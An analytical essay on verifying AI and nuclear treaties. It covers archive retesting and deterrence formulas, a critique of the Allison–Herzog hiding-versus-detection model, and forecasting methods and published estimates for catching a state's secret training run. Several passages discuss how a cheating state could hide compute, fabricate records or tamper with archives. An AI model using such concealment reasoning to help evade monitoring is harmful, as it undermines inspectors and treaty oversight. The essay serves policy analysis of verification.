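Suppose inspectors catch a share $p_0$ of violations at once, and every year they re-examine the archive and find a share $r$ of those still hidden. After $n$ years they have caught

$$P_n = 1-(1-p_0)(1-r)^n.$$

If inspectors catch 30 per cent of violations at once and 15 per cent of the remainder each year, they catch 69 per cent within five years and 86 per cent within ten. The steady 15 per cent is a simplification, because the Olympic doping cases came in bursts after a new method became available.

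A cheater does not fear discovery in five years as much as discovery tomorrow. The leader who gave the order may have left office by then, and a state that has grown powerful through its secret model may be harder to punish. Let $w$ be the share of the penalty's force that remains after each year of delay. The detection probability that counts for deterrence is then

$$D_n = p_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_0)\,r\,(1-r)^{k-1}\,w^k.$$

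A state caught late also keeps what it gained in the meantime. If the gain is $G$ and the penalty for immediate discovery is $L$, cheating is worth $(1-p_0)G-D_nL$ on average. The penalty therefore deters cheating only if $G/L$ is below $D_n/(1-p_0)$.

| Force left after each year of delay | Weighted detection within five years | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 0.98 × penalty |
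| 90% | 60% | 0.85 × penalty |
| 70% | 47% | 0.67 × penalty |
| 50% | 39% | 0.56 × penalty |
| None | 30% | 0.43 × penalty |

If the gain from cheating is half the penalty, immediate detection alone does not deter the cheater, but adding yearly re-examination does, even if each year of delay halves the penalty's force. If the gain is larger than the penalty, five years of re-examination do not deter the cheater. If the inspector had the same 69 per cent chance of discovering the cheating immediately, it could deter cheating for gains of up to 2.2 times the penalty.

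Re-examination can also deter a cheater who is sure of beating today's checks, because nobody knows what inspectors will find with the methods of 2032. However, a government might assume they will find nothing. The inspector could make the threat more credible by publicly solving old test cases, much as the International Testing Agency (ITA) does when it announces that another athlete's stored sample has failed a retest.

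### When an archive does not help

A better method can't recover a signal that nobody recorded. For example, a meter that stores only hourly averages permanently erases the brief dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp used to identify training. Suppose half of the violations that escape at first leave no usable trace in the archive. With the same rates as before, inspectors would catch 49 per cent within five years instead of 69, and could never catch more than 65 per cent. A concealer who knows exactly what a treaty body stores can also try to make sure that its violation leaves no usable trace.

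Archives are usually uneven as well. American codebreakers read about half of the 1944 telegrams from the Soviet civilian intelligence service, but less than 2 per cent of those from 1942 and 1945. The monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were well placed to detect emissions from eastern China, but few stations could locate a similar source elsewhere. The ITA chose which London samples to retest partly by sport, country and intelligence about doping, so the 2.7 per cent that led to violations does not show how many athletes doped. An AI treaty's archive would contain the most about declared data centres, and might contain little about undeclared sites besides satellite images.

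Each new search of stored data can also produce false alarms. If one classifier wrongly flags about 1,000 of a million buildings where no violation occurred, five very different classifiers could together flag almost 5,000, and some of those buildings might no longer exist for inspectors to check. The ITA notes that athletes can ask the laboratory to test a second sealed sample from the same day. Inspectors could similarly keep records from a different sensor to check alarms raised by old data.

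A cheater may have tampered with the archive. After it emerged that urine samples had been swapped at the Sochi Games, investigators retested samples and the IOC charged 43 athletes with doping. Thirty won their appeals, according to Wassong. The court wanted proof of what each athlete had done, though it did not reject the evidence of a state scheme. This would be less of a problem under a treaty, which could make the state responsible for tampering even if no one established which official ordered it.

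AI also lets a government dismiss a damaging old image as a recent fabrication. Inspectors can rebut this if they published a cryptographic commitment to the image when they received it, which proves that the file existed then but not that it was genuine.

Even undisputed evidence may come too late to undo the gain. The IOC gave 46 London medals to other athletes, some many years later, but it could not let athletes run races they had missed. At Rio, the Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova reached the 200 metres final, and Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest runner who did not qualify. Lalova's stored sample has since tested positive, and the Rio 200 metres was the only Olympic event of Nelson's career, according to AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026).

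A secretly trained AI model poses the same problem on a larger scale. The cheating state could use it to improve its weapons or build a better model, and could hide copies even if it agreed to delete the original. Late discovery helps more when the violation is still going on. Chinese factories were still using CFC-11 when scientists found the emissions, so enforcement could stop further damage. Similarly, inspectors who find a hidden data centre after three years can prevent its next training run but can't undo earlier ones.

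### What to store from the first day

Data storage for an AI agreement would have to start on the day the agreement came into force, or earlier if possible. Inspectors can't create a baseline afterwards, and no later method could detect a violation from the first month if nobody had kept the records.

They would need at least four kinds of record. The sizes below are rough estimates that assume two bytes per power reading or image pixel.

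| Record | What to keep | Approximate size | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whole countries at 50-centimetre resolution, with thermal images where available | 77 terabytes for one black-and-white set of China | Permanently |
| Power readings | 1,000 readings a second for the site and for a random 1% of its chips | 63 terabytes a year for a site with 100,000 chips | Ten years |
| Network records | All traffic leaving the site, commitments to internal traffic, and a random sample of that traffic | 3 terabytes a year for each link limited to 100 kilobytes a second | Ten years |
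| Chip ledger | Serial numbers, owners, locations, transfers and proof of destruction | A few gigabytes for 20 million chips | Permanently |

Most of these records are cheap to store. A set of images of China is expensive to buy but fits on about four large hard drives. Internal traffic is the exception, because a single rack sending data at 400 gigabytes a second would produce about 35 petabytes a day, far too much to keep. Commitments for every second of that traffic would take up only about a gigabyte a year, but they are useless for later analysis unless someone also keeps the data behind them. The operator would therefore have to save a random sample of the traffic, and the inspector would choose which moments to sample only after the operator had published its commitments.

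The ten-year period follows the anti-doping rule, though deterrence alone would justify a shorter one. If a penalty keeps 70 per cent of its force after each year, extending the yearly searches from five years to ten raises weighted detection only from 47 to 48 per cent. But later discoveries can still help show how a state cheats and whether to trust it in the next agreement. The chip ledger has to last longer than ten years, because chips diverted in 2027 might still be running in a hidden building in the 2030s. Images from before construction could show when work on that building started.

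A long archive also carries a risk for honest states. Moscow sent its telegrams believing no outsider would ever read them. A government that hands over ten years of power readings today has to worry about what a rival could learn from them with AI in 2036, including secrets that no present method can extract. It may therefore insist on keeping the detailed records itself.

Anti-doping bodies have learned not to leave stored samples with anyone the samples might incriminate. The International Testing Agency will keep all samples from the 2026 Winter Games in its own central storage for up to ten years (ITA, 2026). The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (WADA, 2026) lets the World Anti-Doping Agency take any sample or related data from a laboratory at any time without warning, and resisting can itself count as a violation. Two nuclear powers are unlikely to give an international body that much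 authority over their data centres.

They might agree to store each kind of data differently. Each government would keep its own satellite images, since it needs no permission to collect them, and both would hold a copy of the chip ledger. The power and network records would be encrypted, with one copy kept in the host country and another in a neutral country. The host, the rival and a neutral body would each hold part of the key, and any two of them could decrypt the records together.

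The rival could then reopen an old case without the host's consent, but only if it convinced the neutral body. The host would still have to trust the other two not to open the records together in secret. To reassure the host, the treaty could require them to run any new analysis on a sealed computer that reports only whether the old records show a violation.

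## A formal model of the race between hiding and finding

Stored data gives inspectors a second chance to catch a violation. Allison and Herzog model how the first chance changes as technology improves on both sides. The model covers states that secretly try to build nuclear weapons. AI is one of several technologies that could help them, along with 3D printing and computer simulation. Allison and Herzog present the model as a heuristic for organising the debate, and they repeat in the browser version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), that it is not a forecast.

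### Two scores and a gap

In the model, $P$ measures how well a state can hide a weapons programme, and $D$ measures how well everyone else, including the IAEA and national intelligence agencies, can detect one. In arbitrary units, $P$ is 20 and $D$ is 50 in 2025, which reflects the common view that detection is well ahead.

Hiding improves along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120 (equation 4 in the article):

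$$P(t)=\frac{120}{1+5e^{-gt}}$$

where $t$ is the number of years since 2025 and $g$ is the growth rate. The ceiling stands for physical limits, since even a state with perfect AI advice has to process a lot of material. Allison and Herzog try three growth rates. In "Limited AI" $g$ is 0.23, which would double $P$ every three years if there were no ceiling. In "Disruptive AI" it is 0.33, for a doubling every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" it is 1.19, for a doubling every seven months. They took the last figure from the pace at which some AI capabilities were growing when they wrote.

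Detection improves in steps, with $D$ staying at 50 until year 3, when it jumps to 55, and then rising to 59 in year 7. Steps of this size represent past advances such as routine high-resolution satellite images, or wiping surfaces in nuclear plants to look for traces of uranium.

The gap between the two scores determines $p(t)$, the probability of detecting an attempt (equation 5):

$$p(t)=0.1+\frac{0.9}{1+e^{\kappa\,[P(t)-D(t)]}}$$

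Here $\kappa$, normally 0.4, sets how sharply the probability of detection falls as hiding improves. That probability is 89 per cent when $D$ is five points higher, 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 21 per cent when $D$ is five points lower. It never drops below 10 per cent, because even a very well hidden programme might be discovered by chance.

Equation 2, earlier in the article, has the opposite sign in the exponent, so better hiding would make detection more likely. This must be a misprint, because with that sign the slowest AI progress would produce the most undetected attempts, and the published results show the reverse.

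The last parameter is $\lambda$, the rate at which states try to build a bomb in secret. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years, by assuming that about ten technically capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year. As a check, they count four secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives 0.06 a year, though this count misses any programme that has not been discovered.

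Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of escape, and adding up the result over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts (equation 7):

$$R(10)=\int_0^{10}\lambda(t)\,[1-p(t)]\,dt$$

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.05, the expected number of attempts per decade is 0.5. At most nine-tenths of attempts escape, so $R(10)$ cannot exceed 0.45.

### When hiding overtakes detection

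In the Limited AI scenario, $P$ catches up with $D$ when it reaches 55:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.23}\ln\!\left(\frac{5}{120/55-1}\right)\approx 6.27\ \text{years}.$$

The second upgrade, in year 7, raises $D$ to 59, but by then $P$ has reached 60. Hiding is ahead for the last 3.73 years of the decade. Allison and Herzog calculate an expected 0.17 undetected attempts over the decade, which means about a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

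They then repeat the calculation with a large investment in detection, a "moonshot" that could include AI-enhanced monitoring, thermal satellites and new particle sensors. $D$ rises by 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, reaching 82, and $\kappa$ rises to 0.6. In the Limited AI scenario, $P$ is only 80 after ten years, so it never overtakes $D$, and the expected number of undetected attempts falls to 0.003.

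Multiplying the number of years $P$ is ahead by 0.045 gives a figure within 0.01 of each of the six published results. This works because almost no attempts escape detection while $D$ is ahead, but about 90 per cent do once $P$ is ahead, so undetected attempts then accumulate at $0.05\times0.9=0.045$ a year.

| AI progress | Detection upgrades | Year in which $P$ overtakes $D$ | 0.045 × years ahead | Published result |
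|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Ordinary | 6.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | Ordinary | 4.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative | Ordinary | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited | Large investment | Never | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | Large investment | 7.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | Large investment | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Nearly everything in the model affects the answer through the date when $P$ overtakes $D$. The large investment barely helps in the Transformative scenario because it postpones that date by only four months. It helps a good deal in the Disruptive scenario, but partly because the third upgrade happens to arrive less than six weeks before $P$ would have overtaken $D$.

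Allison and Herzog advise governments to invest early. They claim that when hiding improves fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. This is true in the Transformative scenario, but the gain is tiny. Moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 gives finding about seven more weeks before hiding overtakes it. The claim is false in the Disruptive scenario, where doubling the first ordinary upgrade delays this by six months and moving either upgrade forward by two years changes almost nothing.

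### When opportunity attracts more attempts

More governments might try to build a bomb if they expected to get away with it, so in a second set of runs $\lambda$ grows with the gap. It is two and a half times the normal rate when $P$ leads by 40 points and approaches four times as the lead grows.

This changes nothing in the Limited scenario, where $P$ never gets far enough ahead. In the Disruptive scenario with ordinary upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.26 to 0.36. In the Transformative scenario it rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one. The large investment lowers the expected number from 1.44 to 0.90. The parameters printed in the article give about 1.34 instead of 1.44, which makes the reduction a little under a third rather than the published 37.5 per cent.

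The base rate of cheating attempts, 0.05, never falls, however good detection becomes. At the start of the decade a state would be almost certain to get caught, yet the model assumes it is as likely to try cheating as when the two scores are equal. Attempts should become less common once an inspector clears the deterrence threshold, and the model omits this benefit of detection.

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, they think governments would gain more by restricting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

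### Assumptions that decide the winner

Hiding ($P$) has a ceiling of 120, while detection ($D$) never gets above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the large investment. $P$ must therefore eventually overtake $D$ in every scenario, and the speed of AI progress only determines when. Hiding's long-run win is thus an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

The detection steps are also the same at every speed of AI progress, so when AI goes from doubling every three years to doubling every seven months, only the hider benefits. Allison and Herzog write that AI could also plausibly lead to "massively enhanced surveillance", but detection doesn't improve faster with faster AI progress in any of their scenarios. The robustness checks in their appendix vary six parameters, none of which controls how detection grows.

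Suppose instead that AI helps both sides equally, so that detection follows the same S-curve from its own starting point of 50:

$$D(t)=\frac{120}{1+1.4e^{-gt}}$$

Now $P$ does not overtake $D$ at any growth rate. The expected number of undetected attempts falls to nearly zero in the Limited and Disruptive scenarios, and from 0.40 to about 0.13 in the Transformative scenario. Some risk remains in the Transformative scenario because both scores get close to 120 within a few years, and the detection probability is only 55 per cent when the scores are equal.

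That remaining risk depends entirely on the ceilings. With Transformative growth, the expected number is below 0.01 if the detection ceiling is 130 and about 0.3 if it is 110. Nobody can measure such a ceiling or say what 20 points of hiding ability would mean in practice.

At least one doubtful assumption favours the finder. Allison and Herzog justify their value of $\kappa$ by the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions. But with that value and the starting gap of 30 points, equation 5 gives a detection probability above 99.99 per cent. A probability of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead for $D$ of only about five points. If $P$ started at 45 to give that lead, it would overtake $D$ within ten months even in the Limited scenario, and the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.4 instead of 0.17.

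They also write that raising the minimum detection probability from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the Transformative scenarios. By their equation, it would reduce the risk by only about 6 per cent, since 85 per cent of attempts would still escape detection instead of 90. Halving the risk would require a minimum detection probability of 55 per cent.

### How slowly do inspectorates adopt AI?

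Allison and Herzog would reply that detection does improve in steps, usually after a crisis. Besides the Iraqi case, they note that Cold War fears led to the first American spy satellites, and that officials began combining trade, shipping and network data after exposing the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling ring. Hiding, by contrast, benefits from commercial products. A company that trains a model to be good at science and engineering in general also unintentionally makes it more useful to a bomb designer. Detection equipment has few buyers and usually has to be custom-built.

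The IAEA's own documents support them on speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) reports on a January 2025 workshop where IAEA staff and 30 outside experts found that AI was already helping to sort public information and review surveillance footage. They also listed obstacles, including limited computing infrastructure, information security and the need to keep people in charge of conclusions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) named AI and other advanced analysis tools among 17 top priorities that need outside support. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions. The agency also wants to process documents in many languages on a secure network with no outside connection, so it can't send them to a commercial AI service.

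Governments have not pushed the agency to move faster. At a 2025 meeting to prepare the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty's members again sidelined new detection technology, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue more broadly that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. That is a good argument about writing rules, but an inspectorate can often adopt better software under its existing rules.

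By May 2026, European inspectors were introducing an AI tool at nuclear plants across the EU to help review footage from cameras that record what happens between visits. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the tool can cut the number of events that inspectors must examine closely from 700 in six months to 11. It claims that the tool still catches everything relevant but gives no measured miss rate. Developers train the models quickly and then spend much longer testing them with inspectors. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* identifies the lack of pretrained models for this kind of footage as one difficulty.

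National intelligence agencies have moved faster. In 2017 the Pentagon started Maven, a programme that uses AI to recognise objects in images and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, took over the image-analysis part in January 2023 (NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*). By May 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users (Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025), four times as many as in March 2024 (MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*), so the number had doubled about every seven months. With help from computer vision, analysts went through 40 per cent more images in a year (Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*).

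These figures come from the agency's director and are counts of users and images, not of hidden sites found. Maven also took eight years to reach 20,000 users. Still, the figures fit a curve better than two small steps in a decade. In the model, $D$ covers national intelligence as well as the IAEA, so the slowness of a treaty body only partly justifies the assumption.

A compromise is to let detection follow the same S-curve as hiding, but only after a delay. $D$ then stays at 50 until inspectors begin to adopt AI. They keep their lead if they start before $P$ reaches 50, and lose it otherwise. The longest delay they can afford is

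$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(\frac{5}{1.4}\right),$$

which comes to 5.5 years in the Limited scenario, 3.9 years in the Disruptive one and 13 months in the Transformative one. The IAEA needed about a year just to get from its workshop to a list of priorities. A body that slow could probably keep up with moderate AI progress but not with the fastest kind, even if AI were just as useful for detection as for hiding. An intelligence agency that already uses AI every day would have a better chance.

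### From uranium to chips

The basic strategy of nuclear inspection also applies to AI. A warhead can be assembled in a small laboratory, so inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium production, which usually needs large plants. An AI treaty would likewise focus on large training runs, which are harder to hide than research.

The argument about slow institutions probably applies even more strongly to an AI treaty. The IAEA has had decades to develop its methods, and detection's 30-point lead in the model reflects that experience. An AI inspectorate would start from nothing, and a government that disguised its work well at declared data centres might be ahead of the inspectors on the first day.

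Uranium has two features that help inspectors and that chips lack. Physics largely fixes how much of it a bomb needs, whereas the same amount of computing takes less electricity with each generation of chips. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect long afterwards, and the IAEA wants to get better at dating them. A chip used for a forbidden training run carries no comparable trace once the operator erases its memory.

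AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is less excludable than nuclear technology, meaning it is harder to keep others from obtaining it. That is clearly true of a finished model, which anyone with the file can copy, but less true of the latest chips, which come from very few factories.

A single gap between hiding and detection also fits AI poorly. For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, hiding has a low ceiling because no software can remove 130 MW of heat, so the minimum chance of detection should be well above 10 per cent. The ceiling is much higher for invented records. The model would need a separate $P$ and $D$ for each of the inspector's jobs, and the two scores might cross for only some of them.

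The published numbers of undetected attempts also can't be carried over to AI, because they depend on a rate of attempts based on nuclear history and there has not yet been an AI treaty to break. The model gives each attempt a single chance of detection, set by the gap when the attempt begins. It ignores how long detection takes, so an alarm after a 29-day training run would count the same as one during construction. It also omits later improvements in detection that might expose a programme already under way.

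An AI treaty could change the growth rate, which a uranium agreement cannot do. If it slowed AI progress from the Transformative pace to the Limited one, hiding would overtake detection after six years instead of one, even with ordinary upgrades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that might bring this delay if states obeyed it. Daley's reference case would bring much less delay, because both countries would keep developing AI.

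## How forecasters judge the balance

A forecaster can start with a question that future events can settle, then estimate the chance of detection for each type of evidence instead of giving a single score for hiding or finding. The forecaster then judges how much AI will raise or lower each chance and how soon, combines the results, and says in advance what would change the answer.

### A question that events can answer

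"Does AI help inspectors more than cheaters?" is too vague to forecast, because people could disagree about the answer even with all the facts. A better question is "If a government starts a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations in 2029, at an undeclared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, will the other government find out before the run ends?" This specifies the violation, the size of the site and the deadline. The forecaster also has to say what inspectors may check. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training computation or the split between training and inference, would not be enough.

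Even this question is flawed, because if a run goes undetected, it may be years before anyone learns that the answer was "no". The known cases would all be successes, so inspectors would look perfect however many violations they missed.

Forecasters therefore also need questions that events will answer with a clear yes or no. For example, by the end of 2028, will an AI system in a published blind test find at least 80 per cent of the data centres above 10 MW in a country it has never searched, while wrongly flagging no more than one in 10,000 other buildings? In a country with a million buildings, that limit would allow up to about 100 false alarms, each of which inspectors would have to investigate.

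### Estimating each type of evidence

Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For chip purchases, that might be smuggling into China, where the cases Epoch AI documented could be anywhere from less than a fifth of the total to nearly all of it. Public data on other kinds of concealment is rarely better, so forecasters have reason to doubt any precise probability of detection.

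Asking several people also helps. In one common procedure, each forecaster studies the evidence alone and gives a numerical estimate. The group discusses the differences, everyone gives a second estimate in private, and an organiser averages the second estimates.

AI can raise or lower each estimate, and these effects are easy to combine when expressed as odds. A 50 per cent chance of detection means odds of 1 to 1. If AI-aided searching triples those odds, the chance rises to 75 per cent, and if AI-aided disguise divides them by three, it falls to 25 per cent. If both happen, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

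But the two sides may not adopt AI at the same time. If the cheater uses it immediately and the inspectorate takes three years to approve its own system, the chance of detection is 25 per cent for three years and 50 per cent afterwards. The ten-year average is 42.5 per cent, but a cheater would act in the first three years.

National intelligence agencies might move faster, but forecasters can't assume they already have the tools they need. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they develop and start using ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

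Adopting AI late hurts inspectors less when the hidden object has to stay hidden for years. OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. At that rate, the field would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, far more than today's military planning allows for. Rapid progress in detection would also be a problem for the owner of a secret data centre, unless the forbidden run took only 29 days.

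### When both sides invest more

AI will probably increase the effort on both sides, but equal increases don't necessarily cancel out. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

With software, the attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If both search only a little, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. If both search almost exhaustively, the defender will have fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

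Under a treaty, the concealer is in the position of the software's defender. It has to fix the flaws in its own disguise, while the inspector looks for one that remains. Let a disguise have ten flaws, and let each side independently find a share $s$ of them. A flaw gives the site away if the inspector finds it and the concealer does not, which has probability $s(1-s)$. The chance that at least one flaw does so is

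$$1-\bigl(1-s(1-s)\bigr)^{10}.$$

The last column of the table changes one assumption: the concealer cannot fix the tenth flaw even if it knows about it.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Detection if the concealer can fix all ten | Detection if it can fix only nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 96% |
| 99% | 9% | 99% |

If a cheater can fix every flaw in a disguise, more investment helps the inspector at first and the cheater later. If even one flaw can't be fixed, more investment helps the inspector in the end. Fabricated records may be fully fixable, because software can correct any inconsistency it finds. A 130 MW site is closer to having an unfixable flaw, because it always has to release its heat somewhere.

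The example assumes that both sides search equally well and that the inspector recognises a flaw when they find it. Heat is often easier to find than to recognise as a sign of cheating, because a smelter is hot too. Still, a forecaster who expects rapid AI progress should ask which traces would remain if the concealer made no mistakes.

### Combining the estimates

Return to the undeclared site in the question above, and give each type of evidence an illustrative chance of exposing it in time: 0.5 for satellite and thermal images, 0.3 for electricity records, 0.3 for chip purchases, and 0.4 for insiders and intelligence. If the four are independent, the site escapes only when all of them fail, so the chance of detection is

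$$1-(0.5\times0.7\times0.7\times0.6)\approx 85\%.$$

The total falls to 57 per cent if AI-aided concealment halves all four chances, and rises to 97 per cent if AI-aided detection raises each of them by half.

These results depend on the channels being independent. At the other extreme, if the weaker channels succeed only when the strongest does, four channels are no better than the best one, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. The middle column below assumes that the channels are independent half the time and fail together the other half.

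| Effect of AI | Independent | Half and half | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every chance | 57% | 41% | 25% |
| None | 85% | 68% | 50% |
| Raises every chance by half | 97% | 86% | 75% |

In the middle row, the inspector's chance of detecting cheating falls by 35 percentage points if the channels all fail together instead of independently, and by 28 points if they stay independent but AI halves each channel's chance of detection. A forecaster who studied how AI affects satellite images but assumed the channels were independent would therefore miss the larger effect.

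Dependence between channels can also help the inspector. A concealer that generates its own power won't appear in the utility's records but is easier to see from above, so overhead images may work best where electricity records fail. If each channel caught what the others missed, the four together could in principle catch every violation.

AI affects how likely detection channels are to fail together, as well as each channel's own chance of detecting a violation. A cheater can use it to base every record and cover story on a single plan. Inspectors can also make joint failure more likely by using one AI model to read images, customs data and intercepted messages, because a blind spot in that model would affect every channel.

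In practice, it is easier to estimate each method's chance of detection, assuming the earlier ones have failed, than to guess how dependent the methods are on one another. For each estimate, the forecaster has to imagine a concealer good enough to have escaped so far. Suppose images have a 0.5 chance of finding the site, and chip records have a 0.2 chance of exposing it if images miss it. If both fail, electricity records might have a chance of 0.1, and if those fail too, insiders might have a chance of 0.3. The overall chance of detection is then $1-(0.5\times0.8\times0.9\times0.7)$, or about 75 per cent.

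False alarms add up too, to almost 4 per cent of innocent sites if each of the four channels independently flags 1 per cent.

### Detection when the prize is close

A government might cheat even if it expects the other side to find out. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, 2026) models the choice of whether to cheat as a game between two states racing towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the game, neither state can directly observe whether the other complies.

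In the first stage of the game, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, each state chooses in every period until AGI arrives whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

Domestic oversight comes first because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove its compliance to others. Registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports would produce the evidence a rival wants. Either state can block this exchange, and if one doubts that the other will open up, both may stay opaque even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so RAND suggests easing that state's burden through technical assistance or shared monitoring.

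In the second stage, verification deters less as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near. Part of the punishment for cheating is the loss of future cooperation, and little of that future remains. The deterrence formula from the simple inspection game gives a rough picture. Let a year of continued restraint be worth $b$ to each state, and let $T$ be the number of years they expect before AGI. A cheat who is caught loses $bT$, so deterrence requires

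$$p > \frac{G}{G+bT}.$$

With $G=3$ and $b=1$, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 per cent when AGI seems nine years away, 50 per cent at three years, 75 per cent at one year and 97 per cent at one month. If the gain from cheating also grows as AGI approaches, the threshold rises faster. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND's model.

Fear of catastrophe can partly substitute for detection, because a state that expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes has a reason not to cheat, whether or not anyone is watching. RAND finds that this fear doesn't stop a state that cheats in order to reach AGI first. In the last months before AGI, the only threats that may still deter such a state are those that will matter to it after AGI arrives. RAND advises governments to develop these threats while ordinary punishment can still support them.

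The game gives forecasters a reason to predict detection and compliance separately. An announcement that AGI is a year away could suddenly weaken a treaty without changing what sensors can detect. The game is a theoretical argument, however, and does not estimate how likely any real government is to cheat.

### The few published estimates

The most explicit numbers come from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's scenario of a verified agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but includes an estimate of how much computing China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both countries acted competently, it estimates that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States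 unambiguous evidence of a violation.

In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth as much computing power as the open projects combined.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, estimates in his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* that 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be traced. He reasons that a handful of companies design and make AI chips, most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to the rest. By his account of the calculations, the hidden 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large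 data centres that states could declare. They add that verification hardware might raise the cost of each new data centre by 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Smuggling is a reason to doubt that so little would stay hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, about 3.3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and more than twice the hidden share in Alexander's account. However, an inspector who can visit Chinese data centres might still find smuggled chips. The same chips would also be only 0.3 per cent of a stock of 200 million in 2029. To hide 1.5 per cent of that stock, a government would need three million H100-equivalents, so it would have to divert many newer chips.

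These figures estimate how much computing a state could hide, not how likely it is to be detected. The plan is meant to work even if some cheating succeeds, because the open projects would stay ahead. Daley's reference case has no such margin for cheating. A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass the illustrative threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in about six days.

The plan's margin would also shrink if researchers discovered much more efficient methods. One participant in an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that once extremely efficient algorithms for superintelligence exist, each government could run such systems without the other knowing. Another replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would leave small secret projects far behind. Alexander accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once university-grade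 hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

Other researchers judge feasibility without giving a probability. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart consider verification of many agreements "likely feasible", even at short notice, if governments have the political will and the monitored countries take part. They rely on inspectors' physical access to make up for missing technology, because most of the methods they examined need years of research. They expect keeping track of chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They think developers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside existing chips and monitor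 them. In July 2026 Alexander still put the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, presumably because such estimates count from the start of a serious effort.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for their 2025 working paper. They found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified and concluded that any one of their six largely independent layers could verify compliance if fully implemented.

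The independence of detection methods is doubtful for an undeclared site, where only whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence apply. A small, loyal team would weaken all three, although intelligence agencies can also intercept communications. Forecasters should therefore not multiply the six chances of escaping detection as if they were independent.

No published expert survey or question on a public forecasting platform appears to cover the chance that inspectors would detect a secret training run. The available estimates come mostly from one group and people close to it.

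### The best case for each side

The argument that inspectors will benefit more starts with physical limits. The United Nations brief predicts that AI will rely more on computing power as its abilities widen. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see a good deal of each other's frontier projects as long as these need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

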